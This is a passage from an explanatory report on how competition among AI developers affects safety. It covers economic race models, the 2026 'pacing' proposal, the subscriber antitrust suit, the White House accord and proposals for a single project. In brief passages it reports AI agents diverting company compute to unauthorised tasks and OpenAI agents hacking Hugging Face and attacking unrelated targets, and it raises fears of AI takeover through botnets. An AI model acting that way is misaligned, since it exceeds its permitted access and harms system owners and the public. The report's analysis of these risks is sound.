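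Waiting provides information about whether the technology is dangerous. In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, Bayes's rule lowers the chance that the technology is disastrous to about 8 percent. A sector should switch to the new technology when the extra output is worth more than the expected loss, which is the yearly chance of a disaster, times the chance of being stuck with the technology, times the damage.

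The best path is to adopt the new technology very slowly, starting in the sectors where it would do the least harm. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output, and that half of the sectors could not switch back to the old technology. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, the best path takes about 40 years to reach every sector. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent a year, it takes almost 60.

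Private firms apply the same test but count only the damage to themselves, so they switch too early. They may also switch in the wrong order. Social media platforms, for example, could profit from filling their sites with disinformation even if it were disastrous for democracy, so they might be among the first to adopt the technology when they should be among the last. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage to everyone else could correct this, but governments will rarely know enough to set so many taxes. Acemoglu and Lensman show that governments could still improve matters by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until people have learned more about it.

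The model behind this result has no competition within a sector, though people often cite the result as a reason to fear competition. A single firm in each sector decides whether to use the technology and keeps all of the sector's output as profit. Firms adopt it too quickly only because they do not pay for the harm it causes others, so merging them would not solve the problem unless the merged company had to pay for that harm. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate regardless of how many sectors use the technology. If people learn mostly by using it, some early adoption is worth the risk.

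Investors who ignore a shared danger can build too little AI capacity as well as too much. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that divert some of a company's computing power to unauthorised tasks, which raises the risk of a loss for everyone. Investors ignore the risk they add, so they can build too much capacity. But in an example with two industries, they build too little in one of them. More capacity there would make the other industry's product scarcer and more valuable, which would draw the AI agents in that other industry back to useful work.

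Rivalry worsens the problem in Acemoglu and Lensman's model because a developer that waits may lose to a competitor. In standard investment theory, high uncertainty is a reason to delay a project. Tan points out in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China have instead sped up their spending on AI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Tan explains this as a pre-emption game, in which each side acts early for fear that the other will get there first. A company that expects to lose its market in two years has little reason to wait five years for more information.

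### How much of the danger comes from rivalry

Companies may develop AI too fast both because they want to beat each other and because they don't bear the whole risk, and it would help to know which matters more. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the two effects. His model has three laboratories and covers the period between AI becoming able to automate the engineering of new AI models and AI surpassing human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its compute to spend on improving its AI models. If the laboratories go more slowly, more safety research has been done by the time they reach each level of ability. A catastrophe at any one laboratory ruins all three.

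Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a laboratory would accept it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of a catastrophe when the numbers are small. If one rule bound all three laboratories, they would accept a month's delay that reduced the danger by 0.25 percent, enough to make up for getting their profits later. A laboratory deciding alone ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to the other two, so it requires a reduction of 0.75 percent. The chance of beating them to the market adds another 7.5 percentage points. The laboratories therefore race, because each refuses a month's delay that would reduce the danger by less than about 8.3 percent.

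With three laboratories racing, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, compared with 69 months and 6 percent under a common rule. With three separate laboratories but no prize for being early, the chance would be 12 percent. If the prize remained but each laboratory took full account of the danger it created, the chance would be 33 percent. Removing either force eliminates most of the added risk, because a company that bears only a third of the risk needs only a third of the reward to take it. It is therefore misleading to attribute a fixed share of the danger to rivalry, since Gan's figure is 91 percent or 39 percent depending on which force he removes first.

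In the model, adding laboratories makes the race faster. Two laboratories would spend 11 percent of their compute on capability research, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Three would spend 50 percent. Four would spend 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 81 percent. By the same formula, a single laboratory would accept the same delays as under the common rule, because it would have no competitors and would stand to lose the whole industry's profits.

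These figures depend heavily on Gan's starting assumptions. He takes the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that three racing laboratories spend half of their compute on research. When he starts from 25 percent instead, the chance of a catastrophe is about 4 percent under a common rule and still more than six times as high with racing, but rivalry accounts for less than half of the difference on average. The model also leaves out revenue from customers and any loss to the public. It helps explain how the two forces interact but is not evidence that AI is this dangerous.

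Gan also finds that complete openness would stop the race. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Advocates of openness could cite this result, but it depends on every laboratory publishing everything immediately, and real developers publish late and keep some research secret. The model also covers only the danger of losing control over AI, not the danger that criminals could use what the laboratories published.

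*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors by a different argument. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect the outcome to be worse than if nobody had built the technology. Dziuda explained to UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that dropping out would not protect a firm, because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it had taken part. That may help explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. When there are only a few firms, giving each more resources can make them safer, because they can put more into precautions as well as speed.

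The two models make different predictions about what happens when one company slows down by itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect its rivals to slow down too, provided the rivals believe the slowdown is real. In Gan's model, when one of three evenly matched laboratories slows down slightly, the other two also slow down if the prize is more than three times the rest of a laboratory's value, and speed up if it is less. Even if one laboratory cuts its research almost to nothing, the risk falls only from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

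### Rivals that can watch each other

Companies in a long race can see what their rivals do and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances steadily. There is no danger unless a firm's models get ahead of safety research, in which case both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

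The firms race when the danger is low, but racing is no longer stable when the danger is high, and they can then keep to the speed of safety research without any agreement or government intervention. Between these levels, either outcome can last, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The boundaries depend on how much a firm's progress adds to its own profits (α) and takes from its rival's (β), and on the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed (g). Restraint becomes possible when the danger of racing reaches (1 − g)(α − β), and racing stops being stable above (1 − g)α. If α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half of top speed, those levels are 0.5 and 1.

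When safety research is faster, a firm gives up less by keeping pace with it, so both boundaries fall. Restraint can therefore come from self-interest alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could likewise lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms agree about how great the danger is. Real executives disagree about this, and one who thinks the danger is small will race even if it is large.

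Fudenberg and Koh also contradict the advice to keep rivals ignorant. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a lead before its rival notices, so it gains more from cheating and restraint is harder to maintain. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team uses knowledge of a rival's skill only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. When firms can respond to each other, the same knowledge lets each of them stay slow without fear of a surprise. That looks more like today's AI industry, where developers release models every few months and watch each other closely. Secrecy would be safer only in a short race towards a single finish line.

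### What customers and courts can do

Companies in many industries race to market without abandoning safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that regulators, courts and customers keep drug companies from competing by skipping precautions, because they make the companies bear much more of the cost of a dangerous product. Drug companies still race to discover medicines, but they cannot profitably go below a minimum standard of safety.

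The same pressures exist in AI. Customers who want a reliable product will pay less for one that fails. A scandal damages a company's reputation, and people the company has harmed can sue. Being first may also be worth less than it is in the models, because a company that arrives later can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research. That would give companies less reason to hurry.

Askell and colleagues think these incentives are weaker in AI than in older industries. Customers can rarely judge how safe a complex model is, and the company that built it may not know either. Many of the people it could harm are not customers. Liability is also limited because a company can't pay more than it has. A company worth $100 billion that caused $2 trillion of damage could pay for at most 5 percent of it. Even if courts worked perfectly, liability would give the company no financial reason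 to prevent the other 95 percent, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no courts to enforce it.

Even the threat of losing everything may not make developers careful if the reward for winning is large. In one game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), only the careless developer suffers when something goes wrong. Two careful developers earn 59 points each, while a careless one facing a careful rival earns 121.6 unless it has an accident and loses everything. Careful behaviour is therefore stable only if the chance of an accident is above 51.5 percent. If both developers are already careless, the chance has to exceed 92 percent before either would become careful alone, because a careful developer facing a careless one earns only 5.4. These thresholds depend on the payoffs chosen for the game, but they show why it can take much stronger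 incentives to end a race than to prevent one.

### The race to the top

Competition could also raise standards through a race to the top, in which rivals copy each other's better safety practices to win staff, customers or a good reputation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says this happens mainly through recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which one it was. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in it. He has seen similar effects, though less often, with customers and the media.

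This mechanism is plausible. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and expensive, many of them care about safety, and they understand the technology better than most customers. A company that loses several of them over a missing policy has a financial reason to adopt it. But the evidence in the essay is Amodei's own account of his company's success, and he has an interest in believing it.

The mechanism also has limits. Recruits can see that a company has published a safety policy, but not how carefully the company follows it. Rivals are therefore most likely to copy practices that are cheap and easy to see. Delaying a profitable model for three months is visible but very expensive, so few rivals will copy it. Researchers will also lose some of their bargaining power if AI takes over more of their work.

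Amodei admits that the race to the bottom is "very real". He also sees a conflict in his own strategy, because a company influences its rivals most when it leads, but taking the lead speeds up the whole field. In the same essay, he calls for laws to slow frontier development, so he evidently doesn't expect companies setting a good example to be enough.

### When competition helps and when it harms

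Competition tends to improve safety when the people who can reward or punish a company can see the danger and care about it. If a coding assistant deletes its users' files, it will lose those users to one that doesn't, because they notice the fault quickly, suffer from it themselves and can easily switch. More competitors should make such failures rarer, and a monopolist would have less reason to fix them.

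Competition does much less to prevent harm when the victims are people other than the customers. If one model refuses to help with a cyberattack and another doesn't, most customers will never notice the difference, and some may prefer the model that refuses less. A developer that spends money on preventing attacks then has higher costs than rivals that don't, and earns little extra revenue in return.

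Loss of control over AI would harm the developer along with everyone else, so even a selfish company has some reason to prevent it. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how much the company gains by being first, how much time it saves by cutting precautions, and whether it can see what its rivals are doing. Askell and colleagues add that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other and if a company that cooperates loses little when another doesn't.

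The same competition can therefore make AI more reliable for the people who buy it and more dangerous for everyone else. Reducing the number of developers is a crude way to limit that danger. In the simplest version of *Racing to the Precipice*, with m and e both at 1, going from five teams to four lowers the chance of disaster only from 80 to 75 percent. Keeping all five but halving their enmity, so that each minds less if another wins, lowers it to 60 percent.

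A lead over rivals could quickly come to matter much more. As long as rivals can match a new model within months, a developer that pauses for testing loses some sales but can recover. Davidson and colleagues think a short lead could become an enormous one once AI does the research. If that happened, each developer would have much more reason to cut its precautions just as its models were becoming more dangerous.

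## Proposals to coordinate rivals or merge them into one project

If competition makes each developer less careful, the developers could agree to slow down together, or a government could replace them with a single project. In Gan's model, either change would greatly lower the chance of catastrophe. In September 2026 the heads of four leading developers publicly supported slowing down together, and within a week some of their customers had sued them for it.

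### The pacing proposal

Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which frontier models improve, without halting development. Anthropic had suggested something similar in June, in an essay on recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI designs its own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought pausing alone would only change who was in the lead. In July, senior employees of several developers signed a letter about pacing, which Fortune (2026) described as careful and slightly vague. They wrote that the world lacked the tools to slow the whole frontier and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

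On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive made a much more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons to slow down now. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had worked as a devoted group and attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worried that within six to twelve months, more capable agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

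Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believes that an extra year or two of this work before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. In the first, each developer would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this immediately. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei knew that the agreement between developers might be illegal. He wanted the government to mediate,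 or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed the same day. Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, while Musk posted only "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). The promise to admit evaluators is specific enough for outsiders to check, but the agreement that the frontier needs pacing is much vaguer because it sets no speed, starting date or penalty for going faster.

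Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### Rejection, a lawsuit and a White House accord

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. He described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy" and asked why the industry's leaders would want rules that could bankrupt them. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who has often criticised technology companies, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, doubted that companies asking for both more regulation and an exemption were sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push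 For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the companies had approached Congress and regulators about an exemption that Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* called broad. It sounds considerably broader than Amodei's narrow waiver for conversations.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying US subscribers, and they argue that an agreement to improve products more slowly gives subscribers less for their money. They seek an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they prove).

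These four plaintiffs relied almost entirely on the executives' public statements, rather than the secret emails that antitrust plaintiffs usually look for. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance. They present Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

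The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Huamani quotes their objection to a "shortcut" in which rivals "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could "kill us all" if self-serving private agreements control its safety, so both sides claim to be preventing a catastrophe.

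No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, since executives can express the same opinion in public without one. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court dismissed a case in which the plaintiffs had shown that telephone companies behaved alike but had alleged no facts that suggested an agreement. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work may therefore help the plaintiffs more than Amodei's essay does. Damages will also be hard to prove. Eleven days after the suit, OpenAI launched a new personal assistant and a range of other products, which suggests that it was not holding back.

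That same day, 29 September, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of checks. A developer should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team test whether the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee this work. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

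The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Their reactions differed because the four layers cover how well a developer checks its models but don't limit how fast it improves them. The administration had in effect accepted Amodei's first step and refused the second.

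In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. Speed limits would keep AI from fully taking over the design of its successors, and the frontier as a whole would advance at a controlled pace. He said Anthropic had already begun to follow parts of this framework voluntarily. The White House had also made a little progress with China by arranging a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

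### What the proposers stand to gain

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay. In its leaked prospectus, the company outlined a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It had postponed its own public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", in Altman's words.

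A joint slowdown could be profitable for AI developers even if AI were perfectly safe. Rivals in a patent race can all spend heavily and end up with the same odds of winning as before, so an agreement not to spend saves each of them money. Frontier developers spend billions on compute every quarter, so they could save a lot. Executives who support a slowdown may be sincere, but because their companies could profit from it, their support is weak evidence that it is necessary.

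In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way, and he notes that all of them benefit the company. He objects mainly to letting the industry regulate itself. Banks accept resident supervisors because the government requires them and can impose huge fines. Karpf expects that without that threat, evaluators will end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at its client Enron. He would rather see the FTC enforce the law more aggressively, as its former chair Lina Khan has urged.

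Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, are harsher about the request for an antitrust exemption, calling it "a ruse". They still want the companies to hold safety talks, but under a different structure, until Washington has what they regard as real leadership.

Karpf's complaint about self-regulation applies most strongly to the September plan, in which developers would have set their own limits. A law like the one Amodei proposed in November could bind Anthropic even after it changed its mind. Karpf would reply that Anthropic is still writing the first draft, and that Amodei consistently favours rules his company already follows.

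### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover almost every contract, so courts judge most agreements case by case, under the rule of reason. They ask how much an agreement harms competition, whether it also benefits competition, and often whether the parties could have achieved those benefits in a less restrictive way. Courts would probably apply the rule of reason to two developers that shared a method for testing models.

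Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning that they are illegal whatever the reason for them. The standard example is price-fixing, but agreements to limit output also count. Felstead thinks a court might treat a coordinated pause as a limit on output, because rivals would be agreeing not to develop or release products. The companies would then lose without the court considering whether the pause improved safety.

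Even case-by-case review might not let the companies argue that racing is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding, which prevented members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The association argued that price competition would lead to low-quality, unsafe work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good, so a court could ask whether an agreement restricted competition but not whether competition was too dangerous.

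Felstead sees some merit in the argument that AI is different because its worst risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who have no dealings with the developers. A court might therefore be more lenient towards a pause triggered by independent tests. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer, so the possible scale of the harm distinguishes AI from bridges better than who the victims are. To rely on scale, a judge would have to accept disputed predictions about it. The engineers could still ask legislatures for safety standards, and the plaintiffs say the AI companies should do the same.

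How a pause is designed affects its legal risk. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and pause work on any model that fails. Other developers would hear about the failure and stop work on similar models until everyone knew how to make them safe. Felstead thinks there would be little legal risk if each company decided for itself whether to stop, because Section 1 requires an agreement. A formal contract between the companies would carry the most risk. Separate contracts between each developer and the same auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

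### A private agreement, a waiver or a law

A private agreement could start soonest, and the companies could revise it as they learned. But they would choose the terms themselves, could leave whenever they liked and would risk years of lawsuits. The risk of lawsuits may deter even clearly beneficial joint testing and information sharing, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025).

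The government's approval would not necessarily protect the companies. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to support its price and argued that officials had known and gone along. The Supreme Court ruled that only Congress could grant immunity. Trump's approval therefore does not exempt the regular meetings under the White House Accord from the law that applies to any other meetings between rivals.

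This also limits what a waiver could do, because customers and state attorneys general could still sue over safety talks even if the Justice Department and the FTC promised not to. Such a promise would not have prevented the subscribers' suit. To give full protection, Congress would have to pass an exemption, and it could attach conditions such as public minutes, an official at the talks, an expiry date and a ban on discussing prices.

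Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies may already be able to coordinate more than the debate over a waiver suggests. A 1984 law on joint research guarantees case-by-case review for many research ventures and limits damages to actual losses if the companies register. It helps with joint safety research but generally not with agreements to keep products off the market. The Defense Production Act goes further by giving companies a defence against antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the government has approved as necessary for national defence. Manufacturers used it to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. It requires a willing administration, and the present one calls the companies' request for a waiver "moat-digging".

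The agencies could also issue guidance. According to a comment published by the Mercatus Center, they withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them. An article in Lawfare proposes that new guidance promise case-by-case review of good-faith safety research. That would reassure company lawyers about sharing test results but would not settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to improve their products.

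A public rule avoids most of these problems, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. It also binds developers that would not join a voluntary agreement, and voters can hold legislators responsible for it. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. A law is also harder to correct if its limits are wrong, and large developers may shape it to suit themselves. Legislation still seems the best of the three options for limiting the pace of development, while guidance or a narrow exemption would be enough for sharing dangerous test results.

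European companies cannot get a waiver of the kind Amodei wants. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and since then companies have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the legal conditions for an exception. Constantin points out that the Commission has given competitors some reassurance only about joint standards that concern sustainability. Companies can ask the Commission for informal guidance on a new question, but that guidance does not bind the courts.

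EU law is also unusually explicit about technology, since it forbids agreements that limit or control "technical development". In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. It did not object to other parts of their technical cooperation. The case shows why regulators distrust rivals who agree on how good their products should be. A safety agreement among AI developers might still be allowed because, unlike the carmakers' agreement, it would aim to protect the public better.

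### When rivals keep an agreement

Even when an agreement is legal, developers can still have an incentive to break it. Suppose that two equally strong developers decide every quarter whether to keep to an agreed pace. Each earns 3 if both keep to it and 1 if both race. If only one races, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In a single quarter, each earns more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and earn 1 instead of 3.

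Two rival companies may cooperate if they expect to face each other again. Suppose each keeps to the agreed pace until it catches the other cheating, and then races forever. Whether they cooperate then depends on the discount factor, δ, the value today of one unit of profit next quarter. This is lower for a company that is impatient or thinks the market may not exist much longer.

Restraint is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). A company that cheats and is caught after one quarter gets 5 once and then 1 in every later quarter, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. If the cheating goes unnoticed for two quarters, the company gets 5 twice and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.71.

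In general, if cheating takes *k* quarters to discover, a company will keep the agreement only if its discount factor δ, raised to the power *k*, is at least 0.5. A company with a discount factor of 0.9 will keep the agreement if its rival would notice cheating within six quarters, while one with a discount factor of 0.8 will keep it only if the rival would notice within three. Embedded evaluators could help by discovering violations sooner, provided they can tell the other companies. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause had no such mechanism. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but Felstead notes that no laboratory paused, since none could be confident that the others would follow.

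False alarms can also end an agreement. If there is a 5 percent chance each quarter that an honest company will appear to have cheated, an agreement with permanent punishment will last only about five years on average. A temporary punishment, such as racing for a year and then returning to the agreed pace, would let the companies recover from a mistake but would deter cheating less.

The same calculation applies to a price-fixing cartel, which lasts longer when its members can inspect each other's sales and punish anyone who undercuts the price. Felstead calls this "the real quagmire". Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they are also the evidence a plaintiff needs to prove that an agreement exists.

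An agreement becomes much harder to keep if a brief lead can become permanent. Suppose that cheating for one quarter gives a company a probability *q* of a permanent lead, worth 5 in every later quarter, and that otherwise its rival catches it and both race. Restraint now requires δ(1 − *q*) to be at least 0.5, where δ is the discount factor. If *q* is 25 percent, the minimum δ rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If *q* is 50 percent or more, no amount of patience is enough, because later punishment cannot reverse a permanent lead. Recursive self-improvement could raise *q*, so developers are more likely to keep a pact made before AI can do most of its own research than one made afterwards.

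An outsider can also break the agreement by making restraint less profitable. Suppose a Chinese developer that has not joined takes enough customers to reduce the payoff from mutual restraint from 3 to 2, while the payoffs from cheating and racing stay the same. The discount factor needed to sustain the agreement rises to 0.75. If the payoff from restraint falls to 1, the companies gain nothing by cooperating instead of racing. Amodei proposes seeking an agreement with China while keeping chip export controls, which would limit how quickly Chinese developers could catch up. However, China may have less reason to cooperate with a country that is trying to keep it behind.

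### One project in place of several

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements between separate parties. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under Section 1. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind became one company, it could develop AI as slowly as it liked without violating that section. US authorities would normally try to block such a merger, so a single project would probably need an act of Congress.

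OpenAI's 2018 charter offered a voluntary way to reduce the number of projects trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". But OpenAI would have had to decide for itself that a rival was both ahead and trustworthy, and companies worth more than a trillion dollars seem unlikely to say that about each other.

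The best-known proposal for a government project came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. People who want a single project because they expect it to be more careful may therefore end up supporting one intended to go faster.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the idea for the research group Forethought in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They found it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guessed that it would be bad. A single project would end racing between Western developers, but the United States and China might race harder against each other. Security might improve, though they were unsure by how much. They were more confident that a single project would concentrate power, and gave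 this great weight.

The model in *Racing to the Precipice* can be used to show that a merger may not make a race safer if it makes the remaining competitors more hostile. Suppose five Western companies and one Chinese developer are racing, with *m* at 1 and enmity at 0.3, so that none of them minds very much if another wins. The chance of disaster is 44 percent. If the five Western companies merge and enmity stays the same, the two remaining teams take every precaution and the chance falls to zero. But if the merger turns a commercial contest into a national one and raises enmity to 1, the chance rises to 50 percent. This example ignores any advantage in skill that the merged project would have.

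Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the usual reasons for a national race to superintelligence are also reasons to avoid one. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, China would know this too and might attack or sabotage an American project that seemed about to succeed. The American government might also lose control of its AI by rushing. If it built superintelligence and kept control, the people in charge would hold enough power to threaten democracy at home.

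Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer restraint as long as it believed the other would hold back too. In the earlier game, racing alone was worth 5 and mutual restraint was worth 3. If racing alone also carries a 50 percent chance of a disaster worth nothing, its expected value falls to 2.5, and neither side wants to cheat, even in a single round. Each country would still race if it thought the other was racing, so both need a way to verify what the other is doing. Both also have to believe the danger is high enough, because a president who puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent would expect 4.5 from racing alone and would race even if the other country held back.

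### Guarding one project and sharing control of it

The case for a single project is stronger on security. If a spy has a 10 percent chance of stealing the best model from each of five similar companies, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 41 percent. Even if a single project were twice as vulnerable as any one of those companies, the chance of theft would be only 20 percent. A single project could also have government guards and military-grade computer security.

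However, a single project might have a more advanced model to steal, and rivals would concentrate their efforts on it. The Manhattan Project had strict wartime security, yet Soviet spies including Klaus Fuchs obtained its plutonium bomb design, which the Soviet Union largely copied for its first test in 1949. A government could also require better security from several companies without merging them, though it would have to protect more sites.

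A single project would concentrate power more than competing companies would, unless its designers took great care. Competing companies can inspect each other's models for secret loyalties and hire employees who leave a rival in protest. A single project would remove those checks, and a government that ran it would have exclusive access to its models as well as armed force. A shared technical fault would also be more dangerous, because there would be no independently built model to detect it with.

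Sharing control with allies is one way to limit this danger. In a 2025 paper on four institutions for governing frontier AI, Haydn Belfield proposes that a US-led public-private partnership with allied countries carry out the most advanced training runs. He thinks it could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than a project led by large technology companies or a single state. The partnership would be part of a wider system of domestic regulation, an international inspection agency and an agreement on advanced chips. Countries without certified regulation could not import those chips, which would give them a strong reason to join.

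Belfield's plan deals with racing better than a purely American project would, because other countries could gain something by accepting the rules. It would still face competition from any country that stayed outside and could make its own chips. Security might be harder, since more governments would need access and each could have its own spies.

The allies would limit an American president's power only if they had real control. Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964, is a partial precedent. The United States initially held a majority of the votes but could not decide important matters without the support of other members. Voting rules alone might not be enough for AI, because a president could send troops to a data centre in Virginia however the other members voted. The partnership would be more robust if some of its computing sites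 were abroad and several governments each held part of the cryptographic key needed to run the model.

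## Will the strongest AI stay in a few hands?

Plans to merge the leading developers, break them up or have them slow down together all depend on the industry having few leaders. If dozens of organisations could soon build equally strong AI, a single project would not keep its lead, and a pact among four companies would not restrain the rest. At the end of 2026, three American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) have the strongest models, and the best model that anyone can download is about three months behind. This narrow lead could widen if AI takes over much of the research.

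### Who has the compute

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that about three quarters of that comes from chips Google designed itself. Compute is also concentrated in the United States, which has received 72 percent of it since 2022, compared with about 10 percent for China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

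OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent what they need. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that, at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, so it is unclear which company used the most.

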